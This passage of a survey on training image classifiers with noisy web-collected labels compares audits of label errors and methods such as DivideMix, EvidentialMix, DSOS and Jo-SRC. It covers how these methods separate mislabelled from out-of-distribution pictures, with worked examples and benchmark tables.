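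Some of that noise breaks the condition in the theorems of Gui and colleagues. According to the confusion matrix of Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 62% of the sweaters had the label "knitwear", but only 42% of the real knitwear did. If a network learned these shares exactly, a sweater labelled "knitwear" would have a loss of 0.48 and correctly labelled knitwear would have a loss of 0.87, so the small-loss rule would select the mislabelled sweaters first.

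Clothing-ADC, a newer clothing dataset, contains over a million pictures that Liu, Di and colleagues collected through general Google searches such as "white cotton fisherman sweater" (*Automatic Dataset Construction (ADC)*, 2024). Three workers judged each of 20,000 labels as correct, incorrect or unsure. By their votes, 22.2% of these labels were wrong and another 10.5% were ambiguous.

| Collection | Pictures checked | Wrong labels | OOD pictures |
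|---|---|---|---|
| WebVision | 200,000 | about 34% | not counted |
| mini-WebVision | about 6,000 | 29.7% | 24.4% |
| Google search, butterflies and moths | 1,000 | not counted | at least 34.2% |
| Clothing1M | 72,409 | 38.5% | not an option |
| Clothing-ADC | 20,000 | 22.2–32.7% | not counted |

For comparison, *Hard or Mislabeled?* puts the share of wrong labels at 11.1% in ImageNet, whose builders had people check the pictures. The share in web collections is two to three times as high. Of the audits in the table, only the mini-WebVision audit splits the wrong labels into closed-set noise and OOD pictures, so the four-fifths figure comes from a single dataset.

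Liu, Di and colleagues also used the 20,000 judged labels to test four programs that look for label errors. The loss-based method of Cheng and colleagues had an F-score of 0.48, and confident learning had 0.44. The best program, which compares each picture's features with those of similar pictures, had 0.57. These scores are low, since flagging every picture as wrong would score 0.36 if only the 22.2% judged wrong count as errors, and 0.49 if the ambiguous labels count too. All four programs ran with their default settings, so tuning might have improved their scores.

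### Experiments with a controlled share of wrong web pictures

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) built datasets in *Beyond Synthetic Noise* to show how a network's behaviour changes as the share of wrong web pictures rises, which an audit cannot do. Lu Jiang had also led the work on MentorNet.

"Beyond Synthetic Noise" (Jiang et al., 2020) started from two clean datasets, Mini-ImageNet, with 100 ImageNet classes, and Stanford Cars, with 196 car models. It collected pictures for every class through Google, mostly by searching for the class name and sometimes by searching with a training picture, and removed near-duplicates of the test pictures. Three to five people judged whether each label was correct, and they disagreed on only 11% of the pictures. Of 212,588 pictures, 67,029 (32%) had a wrong label. This share is close to those found in audits of WebVision, although the aim here was to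 gather mislabeled pictures, not to estimate how common they are.

The researchers then replaced between 0% and 80% of the clean training pictures with mislabelled web pictures that carried the same labels. For comparison, they also made versions with the same shares of labels flipped at random. The mislabelled web pictures can belong to any class. Those labelled "ladybug", for example, include flies and other insects that are not in Mini-ImageNet. But the researchers did not count how many were out-of-distribution.

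Wrongly labeled web pictures harmed networks much less than random label flips did. When Jiang and colleagues trained a network from scratch on Mini-ImageNet with 80% wrong labels, its peak accuracy was 48.8% with web noise and 25.9% with random flips. They suggest that a wrong web picture usually resembles the class it is filed under, so the network still learns something relevant from it. The experiment can't separate the effect of this resemblance from that of other differences, such as many of the web pictures also being OOD.

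The second finding is that accuracy fell much less after its early peak with web noise than with random flips. On Stanford Cars with half the labels wrong, a pretrained network dropped from 58.8% to 44.1% under random flips, but only from 78.4% to 76.7% under web noise. Jiang and colleagues conclude that networks may not learn general patterns first when the noise comes from the web, and that stopping early may therefore help less.

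The evidence for this conclusion is indirect, because it comes from test accuracy and not from the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled pictures. A small drop in accuracy could also mean that the network memorised the wrongly labelled pictures late, as usual, but that they did little harm because they resembled their assigned classes. Either way, a user would gain little by looking for the best moment to stop training.

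The third finding is about methods. These tests use the self-paced version of MentorNet, which selects examples with small loss. Mixup blends pictures without selecting among them. MentorMix, the researchers' own method, combines the two by favoring low-loss pictures as partners for blending. The table gives the best accuracy during training from scratch, averaged over the ten noise levels.

| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | Dropout | Mixup | MentorNet | MentorMix |
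|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, random flips | 58.3% | 59.3% | 60.7% | 61.8% | 70.9% |
| Mini-ImageNet, web noise | 64.9% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 65.1% | 67.0% |
| Stanford Cars, random flips | 53.8% | 62.8% | 64.2% | 56.8% | 67.7% |
| Stanford Cars, web noise | 77.7% | 84.1% | 82.5% | 78.9% | 83.6% |

MentorNet, which selects examples by loss, beat ordinary training on Mini-ImageNet by 3.5 points with random flips, but by only 0.2 points with web noise. Mixup did better than MentorNet on both datasets with web noise, and on Stanford Cars plain dropout beat every other method in the table. Jiang and colleagues tuned each method separately at every noise level, so poor settings probably don't explain MentorNet's small gains.

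Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet helped far more. When web noise made half the labels wrong, ordinary training on Mini-ImageNet reached 60.9% accuracy from scratch and 80.3% from the pretrained network. This comparison overstates the benefit of pretraining because Mini-ImageNet's classes come from ImageNet, so the network had already learned them from clean labels.

### Accuracy on WebVision and Clothing1M

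Papers on label noise usually compare methods on mini-WebVision and Clothing1M. The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet's test images after training on mini-WebVision, and accuracy on Clothing1M's hand-checked test set. The Clothing1M result for MentorMix comes from Jiang and colleagues, and Albert and colleagues compiled most of the figures. Their method, DSOS, estimates which images are OOD and pushes their labels towards an even spread over the classes.

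| Method | Networks used at test | mini-WebVision | Clothing1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | one | – | 69.1% |
| Co-teaching | one | 61.5% | – |
| Liu and colleagues' early-learning method | one | 68.7% | 72.9% |
| Mixup alone | one | 71.4% | – |
| MentorMix | one | 72.9% | 74.3% |
| DSOS | one | 74.4% | 73.6% |
| Early-learning method, extended version | two | 70.3% | 74.1% |
| DSOS | two | 75.9% | 74.1% |
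| DivideMix | two | 75.2% | 74.8% |

On mini-WebVision, mixup alone was ten points better than Co-teaching and also beat both versions of the early-learning method. DivideMix was nearly four points ahead of mixup, but it also uses mixup's blending and averages two networks. These figures come from several papers with different code and tuning, so small gaps mean little.

The ranking changes on Clothing1M, where DivideMix beats DSOS by 0.6 points. Albert and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's closed-set noise, which suits methods that correct labels.

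### Why higher accuracy does not show that selection was right

Neither WebVision nor Clothing1M comes with checked labels for its full training set, so these results do not show how many of the selected pictures had correct labels. Higher accuracy could also have come from other parts of a method.

One such part, averaging two networks, raised DSOS's accuracy by 1.5 points on mini-WebVision and 0.5 points on Clothing1M without changing which pictures the method trusted. Pretraining also matters. Xiao, Xia and colleagues trained the same network on the 47,570 hand-checked training pictures of Clothing1M, and it reached 64.5% accuracy from random weights and 72.6% after pretraining on ImageNet. That eight-point gain is larger than DivideMix's lead over ordinary training on Clothing1M, although pretraining can't explain that lead if both start from a pretrained network.

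Some methods raise accuracy without selecting any pictures. In tests by Liu, Di and colleagues on Clothing-ADC, label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's weight to the other classes, reached 81.9%, compared with 80.5% for Co-teaching, 77.0% for DivideMix and 74.8% for ordinary training. With only 50,000 training pictures, JoCoR came first with 72.8%. Changing the weight of individual examples may do little by itself. *Adaptively Point-weighting Curriculum Learning* (2025) found that reweighting raised test accuracy only slightly above ordinary training on the full WebVision set.

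Ordinary training on web pictures can beat training on a smaller, carefully labeled set. Krause and colleagues trained a bird classifier on all the pictures that a search returned for 200 species and reached 87.7% accuracy, against 84.4% with the official training set. For dog breeds, the web pictures did worse than the official set, at 78.5% against 80.6%.

The test sets also hide some selection errors, because every test picture belongs to a listed class. A classifier that has learned to call coyotes wolves scores lower only if training on coyotes has also made it worse at recognising real wolves. Krause and colleagues worried less about cross-domain noise than about confusions between species, partly because the test sets contain no outside classes. In early experiments, the techniques they tried against cross-domain noise did not improve accuracy.

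The pictures that Jiang and colleagues released would allow a more direct test, because people judged the label of each one. Researchers could train on them and count how many of the selected pictures had correct labels. But people judged only whether each label fit, so separating the mislabeled pictures into closed-set noise and OOD examples would take a second round of checking, as in the audit of mini-WebVision.

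## Detection experiments: telling wrong labels from out-of-distribution examples

A method that corrects labels should not relabel OOD pictures, but a high loss does not distinguish them from closed-set noise. Researchers have looked for scores that do. They usually test a score by mixing pictures from another dataset into a clean dataset, so they know which examples are OOD.

### A loss with a middle range

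In EvidentialMix, Sachdeva and colleagues assume that the network should confidently predict the given label for a clean example, confidently predict a different label for a mislabelled one, and be unsure about an out-of-distribution (OOD) one. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the losses of mislabelled examples spread over a wide range and mix with those of OOD examples. EvidentialMix replaces it with an evidential loss, which should put the losses of OOD examples between those of clean and mislabelled examples.

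Under this loss, the network gives each class an amount of evidence, which is its raw score, or zero if the score is negative. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the total S of the results gives the class probabilities p_c. With ten classes and no evidence at all, every class gets 0.1. The loss is

loss = Σ (y_c − p_c)² + Σ p_c(1 − p_c)/(S + 1),

where y_c is 1 for the given label and 0 for the other classes. The first sum measures the error, and the second shrinks as evidence accumulates. With 90 units of evidence for the given label, the loss is 0.01. With the same evidence for a different class it is 1.81, and with no evidence it is 0.98.

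EvidentialMix fits 20 Gaussians to these losses. Components with a mean of at most 0.3 count as clean, those with a mean of at least 0.7 as closed-set noise, and the rest as OOD. Each example goes to the group whose components have the highest total probability for it. The cutoffs make sense if the losses are scaled to run from 0 to 1, as in DivideMix. Dividing the three example losses by the largest gives 0.01 (clean), 1 (closed-set noise) and 0.54 (OOD).

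The method uses two networks. The first uses the evidential loss and only sorts the data. The second trains as in DivideMix, with the clean group as labelled data and the closed-set group as unlabelled data, and leaves out the OOD group for that epoch. The first network then trains on the second's predictions as new labels for examples that are probably closed-set noise. Only the second network classifies the test images.

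Sachdeva and colleagues tested whether wrong labels can be told from out-of-distribution examples on CIFAR-10, replacing some images with images from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. In their plots, the evidential losses formed three distinct groups when 60% of the labels were wrong, and clean examples stayed apart from noisy ones when only one kind of noise was present. They did not report how often the split was correct.

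The OOD images in this test were given random labels, so it covers only easy open-set noise. Sachdeva and colleagues wrote that they did not yet know how to build a harder version, in which each OOD image would be labeled as a class it resembles. Some of the ImageNet images may not be OOD, since ImageNet includes over a hundred dog breeds and "dog" is a CIFAR-10 class. The paper does not describe removing these images.

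### Averaging the prediction and the given label

Albert and colleagues object that the evidential loss does not separate OOD examples from other examples on which the network is unsure. Their own method, DSOS, averages the network's prediction with the given label and measures how spread out the result is. If q_c is the average for class c, the score is the collision entropy

score = −ln(q₁² + … + q_c²).

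The sum in brackets is the probability that two random draws from the averaged distribution give the same class. The score can also be written as

score = −ln((1 + 2a + s)/4),

where a is the confidence in the given label and s is the sum of the squared probabilities in the prediction.

If the network gives the label a probability of 1, the score is 0. If it is certain of a different class, the average of the label and the prediction puts 0.5 on each of the two classes, and the score is ln 2, or 0.69. If it spreads its prediction evenly over ten classes, the average puts 0.55 on the given label and 0.05 on each of the others, and the score is 1.12. OOD examples should therefore have the highest scores, and mislabelled examples should fall in the middle. DSOS counts everything below 0.69 as clean.

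The next table compares the scores on five pictures labelled "wolf" in a ten-class problem. The probabilities are made up, and most come from earlier examples. For the evidential loss, we assume plenty of evidence for every picture except the badge, which has none.

| Picture | Prediction | Cross-entropy loss | Evidential loss | DSOS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear wolf | 0.90 wolf, 0.08 dog, 0.02 cat | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
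| Coyote | 0.80 wolf, the rest spread evenly | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Wolf in the snow | 0.30 wolf, 0.60 dog, 0.10 cat | 1.20 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Husky | 0.02 wolf, 0.97 dog, 0.01 cat | 3.91 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Football badge | 0.10 for every class | 2.30 | 0.98 | 1.12 |

The evidential loss is similar for the wolf in the snow and the badge, so EvidentialMix would drop both as OOD. The DSOS score is just below 0.69 for the wolf, which keeps its label, and well above 0.69 for the badge. But the husky's score is only just above 0.69. If the network gave the husky a probability of 0.10 for "wolf" and 0.90 for "dog", its score would be 0.68 and DSOS would count it as clean.

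This follows from the formula, since the score is below ln 2 whenever 2a + s is greater than 1. That condition always holds when the prediction is split between the given label and one other class, however small the given label's share. Three-class problems have another difficulty, because a prediction spread evenly over the classes scores exactly ln 2, the same as a confident prediction that contradicts the label.

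The coyote passes as clean under all three scores. Each of them starts from the network's prediction, and the prediction agrees with the label.

DSOS fits a mixture of two beta distributions to the scores above 0.69, to separate closed-set noise from OOD examples. If an example probably belongs to the lower-scoring distribution, DSOS changes its label to the class the network predicts. For a suspected OOD example, DSOS softens the label by an amount that depends on v, an estimate between 0 (OOD) and 1 (not OOD). With ten classes, the labelled class gets a weight of about 0.86 at v = 0.2, 0.23 at v = 0.05 and 0.10 at v = 0, where all classes have equal weight. A borderline example therefore keeps much of its label. When 80% of the training set was noisy, the mixture sometimes failed to find the mislabelled group, and Albert and colleagues switched to a fixed cutoff on the score.

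### How well the scores separate the groups

Albert and colleagues compared the scores on CIFAR-100 after replacing 20% of the pictures with ImageNet pictures and flipping 20% of the labels at random. Each AUC in the table measures how well a method, at the end of warm-up, separates one group (clean, mislabeled or out-of-distribution) from the other two combined.

| Score | Clean | Mislabelled | OOD |
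|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Evidential loss | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary entropy of the average | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Collision entropy of the average (DSOS) | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The plain loss was the best score for finding clean examples. The evidential loss was best for mislabelled examples but worst for OOD examples, which it was supposed to isolate. Collision entropy raised the AUC for OOD examples from 0.81 to 0.92 and lowered it by only 0.02 for each of the other groups. The comparison is not quite fair to EvidentialMix, because Albert and colleagues fitted three Gaussians to the evidential loss instead of 20.

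A detector with a high AUC can still make many mistakes. Suppose the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, and a user sets the cutoff to flag 80% of the 10,000 OOD pictures. With an AUC of 0.92, the cutoff would also flag about 5,000 of the 40,000 other pictures, so 61% of the flagged pictures would be OOD. With an AUC of 0.81, 37% would be.

These results also come from easy open-set noise. Each ImageNet picture replaced a random CIFAR-100 picture and took its label, so the label had nothing to do with what the new picture showed.

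### Agreement between two views

Jo-SRC, Yao and colleagues' method, makes two randomly altered views of each picture. It first picks out the examples that look clean, using the divergence between prediction and label. It treats a remaining example as closed-set noise if the network predicts the same class for both views, and as OOD otherwise. The idea is that the network recognises a husky as a dog in either view, while its guess for a badge changes with small details.

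Yao and colleagues tested Jo-SRC on a version of CIFAR-100 in which 80 classes are known and the other 20 are OOD. A fifth of the training pictures are therefore OOD, and some labels of the known classes are also wrong. The table shows the share of examples classified as OOD by Jo-SRC that really were OOD. The second column gives the share expected from choosing at random among all the wrongly labelled examples, calculated from the noise rates.

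| Noise in the known classes | Random choice among wrong labels | Jo-SRC, best epoch | Jo-SRC, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric 20% | 56% | 59.5% | 54.4% |
| Symmetric 50% | 33% | 40.7% | 38.8% |
| Symmetric 80% | 24% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Asymmetric 40% | 38% | 64.0% | 45.4% |

Under symmetric noise, the agreement test beat random choice by at most seven points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Jo-SRC, because its rejected examples also include clean ones, which make the task harder. Still, when 80% of the known classes' labels were wrong, about three in four of the examples it classified as OOD were not OOD. The test was clearly useful only under asymmetric noise, and most of that advantage had disappeared by the last epoch.

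Jo-SRC's training may make such mistakes permanent. Its loss includes a term that pulls the two predictions together for examples it classifies as clean or mislabelled, and pushes them apart for examples it classifies as OOD. If the method misclassifies the wolf in the snow as OOD, this term makes the picture's two predictions less consistent, so the method becomes more likely to repeat the mistake.

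Jo-SNC, the 2026 successor by Sun and colleagues, no longer pushes the predictions apart. It also replaces the agreement test with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions, because the predicted classes tend to agree late in training even for OOD examples. The two tests can give opposite results. Predictions of (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55) have different top classes but a divergence of only 0.007, while predictions of (0.95, 0.05) and (0.55, 0.45) have the same top class and a divergence of 0.17. The cutoff for each class is a running average of the divergences of its examples.

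Jo-SNC also trains differently on the examples it detects as OOD. Jo-SRC trains the network towards nearly even labels on these examples, while Jo-SNC only trains it to predict that the picture does not belong to the class it gives the lowest probability. For the badge, that class might be "horse". This training target is safe even if a husky is wrongly detected as OOD, since a husky is not a horse either.

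In Sun and colleagues' plots, Jo-SNC had a higher F-score than Jo-SRC at finding OOD examples under every kind of noise they tested. They did not report the values.

Both tests would probably fail on the unseen dogs that Wan and colleagues' network classified as cats, because the network would make the same wrong prediction for both views. The coyote labelled "wolf" is never tested, because it already looks clean.

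### Neighbours and yes-or-no classifiers

Other methods use a picture's position relative to other pictures. *NGC* (Noisy Graph Cleaning; Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2021) links each training picture to its nearest neighbours in the network's features and passes label information along the links to correct closed-set noise. It then deletes pictures with low-confidence predictions and keeps only the largest connected group in each class.

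The two selection steps depend on each other. OOD images that resemble clean ones can link their neighbours to a class's main group, and deleting low-confidence images cuts many of these links. Wu and colleagues tested the steps separately and together on CIFAR-100, with half the labels flipped and 20,000 photographs of places added. Each step alone left many OOD images in the selected set, while the combination removed most of them.

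A group of coyotes labelled "wolf" would be harder to remove, because they would lie close to the wolves in the graph and the network would give their label a high probability.

Wu and colleagues also report AUCs between 0.90 and 0.94 for OOD detection, but on new test images, not the training set. The method compares an image's features with the average features of the selected images in each class. The OOD test images came from the same collections as the OOD training images.

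*Learning with Open-world Noisy Data via Class-independent Margin in Dual Representation Space* (2025) trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class. The class probabilities therefore don't have to sum to one, and all ten classifiers can output "no" for the badge. The method treats a training example as OOD if the "no" probability for its given label is close to the highest "no" probability among the other classes.

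As printed, this formula can fail to separate the badge from the husky. Suppose the classifiers give the badge a "no" probability of 0.96 for "wolf" and at most 0.98 for any other class, so the difference is 0.02. For the husky, the "no" probability might be 0.97 for "wolf", 0.03 for "dog" and 0.99 for "cat". The formula uses the highest value among the other classes, which is the one for "cat", so the difference is again 0.02. Using the lowest value instead would separate the two pictures, because the husky's difference would then be 0.94.

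The method also flags a fixed share of examples, and its best setting was 10%. In the CIFAR-100 test with 20 outside classes, a fifth of the training images are out-of-distribution, so flagging 10% would find only about half of them, even if the method ranked every example perfectly.

On new test pictures from the 80 known and 20 outside classes, the method reached an average AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.65 for Noisy Graph Cleaning. With 80% symmetric noise, the figures were 0.64 and 0.59. Noisy Graph Cleaning scored above 0.90 in its own paper, where the OOD pictures came from other collections. OOD pictures from the same collection probably resemble the known classes more, which may explain the lower score here, although the two papers also used different networks and noise.

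### Detectors that depend on a badly trained network

All these scores come from a network trained on the wrong labels it is supposed to help find. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) measured how much wrong labels damage OOD detection. It tested 20 existing detectors on 396 image classifiers trained on correct labels, labels with human errors or labels with artificial errors. The detectors had to separate test pictures of the known classes from pictures in seven other datasets, such as handwritten digits and food.

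When only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUC over all classifiers and detectors dropped by more than 5%. The next table shows four of the detectors, each with its best classifier for each set of labels, so typical results would be lower than these.

| Detector | Correct labels | 9% human errors | 40% human errors | 40% random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top confidence | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
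| Distance to nearest training pictures | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Distance to nearest class (Mahalanobis) | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Feature correlations (GRAM) | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Human labeling errors usually harmed detection less than the same share of random errors. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues explain that random errors lower the network's confidence on all pictures, while human errors cluster in certain classes and pictures, so the network can stay confident about the rest.

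Most of the detectors were poor at separating OOD pictures from known-class pictures that the classifier had misclassified. When the researchers compared only these two groups, the median AUC for top confidence was about 0.5, which is chance. Only four of the 20 detectors had a median of at least 0.6, and none of the others exceeded 0.55. A detector can therefore score well on an accurate classifier because there are few misclassified pictures to confuse with OOD ones. Wrong training labels make the classifier misclassify more pictures, and the detector then flags many of them as OOD.

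Starting from a pretrained network did not solve the problem. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet networks on half the classes in each of two datasets, one of birds and one of aircraft, then tried to detect images from the other half. Detection got worse as they added random label errors, and as the unseen classes became more similar to the known ones.

Cleaning a dataset this way is circular, because a good detector needs a well-trained network, which needs clean data. Methods such as EvidentialMix are designed to get around this by using each rough sorting to train a slightly better network, which then does the next sorting. This can work if the first sorting is good enough, but otherwise its errors carry over into later rounds.

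Detection is harder in a noisy web dataset than in the 2024 study by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, which had no OOD pictures in training. The 2025 yes-or-no paper tested several of the same detectors on classifiers whose training set did contain OOD pictures. The two distance-based detectors, which had been among the best in the 2024 study, had average AUCs of 0.46 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance. A likely reason is that the training set contained pictures of the same 20 outside classes. A new picture from one of these classes then has close neighbours in the training data, so the detector classifies it as familiar.

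### Labels given by resemblance, and outside knowledge

Feng and colleagues tested detection on both easy and hard open-set noise. Prediction entropy helped find OOD examples with random labels but not those labelled as the class they resemble, in line with their theorem. Features from pretrained networks did not change this. A pretrained network may well represent coyotes and wolves differently, but the classifier on top of it still learns from examples of both labelled "wolf".

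A score from CLIP did better on both kinds of noise. CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures to give a picture and a text that describes it similar features. It can be used "zero-shot", meaning without training on the new dataset. The user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a wolf", and CLIP measures how similar the picture is to each phrase. A common OOD score is the highest probability after multiplying the similarities by 100 and applying the softmax function. A low value suggests that the picture fits none of the classes.

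The next table uses made-up similarities for three classes.

| Picture | Similarity to wolf / dog / cat | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clear wolf | 0.30 / 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.997 |
| Coyote | 0.27 / 0.25 / 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Football badge | 0.22 / 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.58 |

A cutoff of 0.95 would catch both the coyote and the badge. CLIP never trained on the coyote's false label, so that label does not affect the coyote's score, however many coyotes in the dataset are labeled "wolf". But the cutoff could still remove the wolf in the snow, since CLIP may also match a half-hidden animal poorly with "a photo of a wolf".

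The user could also add the phrase "a photo of a coyote". If its similarity to the coyote picture were 0.30, the probability of "wolf" would fall from 0.88 to about 0.05. But the user would have to guess which outside classes the dataset contains.

CLIP's advantage over entropy comes from information that the noisy dataset does not have, so the comparison does not show that one formula is better than the other. The advantage also depends on CLIP's training. CLIP was probably trained on many captioned pictures of coyotes, but it may have learned little about rare moths or skin lesions, and captions on the web contain mistakes too. A user can check CLIP's scores on a few hundred pictures labelled by someone who can tell the classes apart.

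## Accuracy experiments: what out-of-distribution examples cost

Confusing a mislabelled picture with an OOD one matters only if it makes the trained classifier worse, so researchers mix OOD pictures into a clean training set and test the network on new pictures of the listed classes. Wang and colleagues did this in 2018 with 40% open-set noise in CIFAR-10, some of it from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Methods that correct labels did poorly because no CIFAR-10 label is right for a house number.

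### Mislabelled and OOD pictures in one benchmark

Sachdeva and colleagues combined the two kinds of noise in the CIFAR-10 test they also used for detection. They made 30% or 60% of the 50,000 training examples noisy by giving a picture a random label or replacing it with a randomly labelled picture from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

The table shows accuracy at the best epoch for the two extremes, in which all the noise is of one kind. "Down-weighting" is Wang and colleagues' method, which gives isolated examples less weight. Sachdeva and colleagues wrote their own version of it because the original code was not public.

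| Noise | Source of OOD pictures | DivideMix, all mislabelled | DivideMix, all OOD | EvidentialMix, all mislabelled | EvidentialMix, all OOD | Down-weighting, all mislabelled | Down-weighting, all OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | CIFAR-100 | 94.3% | 89.3% | 95.3% | 92.9% | 86.3% | 90.4% |
| 30% | ImageNet | 94.3% | 92.4% | 95.2% | 93.2% | 85.8% | 91.8% |
| 60% | CIFAR-100 | 94.4% | 89.0% | 94.3% | 90.6% | 77.1% | 83.4% |
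| 60% | ImageNet | 94.7% | 92.5% | 94.1% | 91.2% | 77.3% | 87.7% |

With 30% noise, replacing mislabelled pictures with CIFAR-100 pictures nearly doubled DivideMix's error rate, from 5.7% to 10.7%. ImageNet pictures did less harm, perhaps because CIFAR-100 has classes such as wolf and bus, which look like CIFAR-10's dogs and trucks.

The experiments in the "all mislabelled" columns use no OOD pictures, so the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet rows repeat the same condition there. Their results differ by up to half a point, which gives an idea of how much results vary by chance.

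Part of the five-point drop comes from having less data to learn from, rather than from the OOD pictures themselves. When 30% of the examples are mislabelled, DivideMix can guess the true classes of most of those 15,000 pictures and learn from them. When the noise is all OOD, those pictures are missing from the training set. Training a network on only the 35,000 correctly labelled pictures would show how much of the drop comes from the missing data, but the benchmark does not include this test.

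The down-weighting method's results support this reading. It does not correct labels, so it cannot recover a mislabelled picture, and it did four to ten points better when the noise was OOD. DivideMix and EvidentialMix did worse with OOD noise than with mislabelled pictures because they are good at correcting wrong labels.

Comparing two methods on the same OOD pictures avoids the problem of missing data. EvidentialMix, which tries to leave OOD pictures out of training, beat DivideMix in three of four such comparisons. It was 3.6 points better with 30% CIFAR-100 pictures but only 0.8 points better with 30% ImageNet pictures, and DivideMix was 1.3 points better with 60% ImageNet pictures. The benefit of leaving out OOD pictures therefore depended heavily on what the pictures were.

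### Heavier noise and a hundred classes

CIFAR-10 with random labels is an easy problem for these methods. Albert and colleagues ran a harder test on CIFAR-100, with ImageNet pictures as the OOD examples. They use ρ for the OOD share alone and ψ for the mislabelled share, whereas Sachdeva and colleagues use ρ for all the noise. In Albert and colleagues' row for ρ = 0.6 and ψ = 0.2, therefore, 60% of the pictures are OOD, 20% are mislabelled and 20% are correctly labelled.

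Each cell gives the accuracy at the best epoch, then at the last.

| OOD | Mislabelled | Ordinary training | Mixup | Arazo and colleagues | Early-learning method | EvidentialMix | Jo-SRC | DSOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 63.7 / 55.5 | 66.7 / 62.5 | 65.6 / 65.6 | 63.9 / 63.7 | 65.1 / 64.5 | 67.4 / 64.2 | 70.5 / 70.5 |
| 40% | 20% | 58.9 / 44.3 | 59.5 / 53.2 | 54.8 / 54.4 | 57.2 / 56.9 | 55.7 / 54.5 | 61.7 / 61.4 | 62.5 / 62.1 |
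| 60% | 20% | 46.0 / 26.0 | 42.9 / 40.4 | 42.5 / 42.5 | 31.2 / 29.6 | 28.5 / 10.5 | 38.0 / 37.1 | 50.0 / 49.1 |
| 40% | 40% | 41.4 / 18.5 | 38.4 / 33.9 | 35.9 / 35.9 | 22.9 / 21.6 | 24.2 / 1.6 | 41.5 / 41.4 | 43.7 / 42.9 |

With 60% OOD pictures, every method except DSOS had a lower best accuracy than ordinary training. EvidentialMix, which was designed for this mixture of noise, reached 28.5%, compared with 46.0% for ordinary training and 50.0% for DSOS.

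This comparison favours ordinary training, though, because it uses the best epoch. By the last epoch, the ordinary network had memorised wrong labels and its accuracy had fallen to 26.0%, and only EvidentialMix did worse. Most of the methods would therefore have helped a user who trained to the end, but a user who knew when to stop would have done better with ordinary training than with any method except DSOS.

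EvidentialMix's collapse to a final accuracy of 1.6%, barely above chance for a hundred classes, is also weaker evidence than it looks, because better tuning might have prevented it. Albert and colleagues trained all the methods except Jo-SRC with their own settings, while Sachdeva and colleagues had chosen EvidentialMix's settings for CIFAR-10.

The last two rows are a fairer comparison of the two kinds of noise than the CIFAR-10 benchmark. Both have 10,000 correctly labelled pictures (100 per class), and they differ only in whether a further 20% of the examples are OOD or mislabelled. Six of the seven methods, all but Jo-SRC, did better with the extra OOD pictures than with the extra mislabelled ones, usually by four to eight points at the best epoch. On CIFAR-10, EvidentialMix and DivideMix lost more accuracy from OOD noise than from wrong labels, but here the methods could repair few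 of the wrong labels, and OOD pictures did less harm.

Albert and colleagues also added the parts of DSOS one at a time in the setting with 20% of each kind of noise. Relabelling the suspected closed-set noise raised the best accuracy from 67.6% to 68.1%. Softening the labels of suspected OOD pictures then raised it to 70.5%. Most of the remaining gain over ordinary training came from mixup.

### Pictures labelled by resemblance

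Both benchmarks give their OOD pictures random labels. Feng and colleagues also tested the hard mode, in which each outside class gets the label of the listed class it most resembles. Their dataset CIFAR100-O takes both the listed and the outside classes from CIFAR-100, so a network cannot recognise an OOD picture because it looks like it came from a different photo collection.

They tested DivideMix, EvidentialMix, DSOS and SSR. SSR, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, selects examples by comparing their features with those of similar pictures. One sentence of the paper swaps the descriptions of SSR and DivideMix, but DivideMix selects by loss, as is clear from the paper's review of earlier work.

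| Method | 20% easy | 40% easy | 20% hard | 40% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.4% | 71.4% | 84.7% | 82.9% |
| DivideMix | 78.3% | 75.4% | 73.8% | 67.5% |
| EvidentialMix | 88.4% | 82.7% | 89.8% | 87.2% |
| DSOS | 84.6% | 76.5% | 85.4% | 83.2% |
| SSR | 88.9% | 87.5% | 89.5% | 87.1% |

With 40% hard noise, DivideMix's accuracy was 15 points below that of ordinary training. The size of this gap is uncertain for two reasons. The figures for ordinary training come from a separate experiment on loss functions, which may have used different training settings. The selection methods also include semi-supervised training and other additions that ordinary training lacks.

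Comparing each method with itself is safer. When 40% of the examples were OOD, giving them the labels of classes they resemble instead of random labels raised the accuracy of ordinary training, EvidentialMix and DSOS by 4 to 12 points and left SSR about the same, while DivideMix lost 8 points. This fits the example of the coyote, which DivideMix puts in its labelled set as a wolf, but it does not prove that false acceptance caused the drop. EvidentialMix's loss should also fail to separate out the hard noise, and EvidentialMix uses DivideMix's training procedure, yet it reached 87.2%. Feng and colleagues caution that these methods have many interacting parts and that some results may depend on untuned settings.

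SSR does not try to detect OOD images, yet it matched or beat the two methods that do, except for small deficits under hard noise. Selecting clean examples well may protect accuracy as much as treating OOD examples separately.

### Why OOD pictures can cost less than wrong labels

Feng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the milder effect of OOD pictures. They define the harm from noise as the extra probability of error compared with the best possible classifier, counting only the listed classes. They consider two extreme networks. A "fitted" network has learned how often each label occurs for a picture and predicts the most frequent one. An "overfitted" network has memorised the label the picture happened to get.

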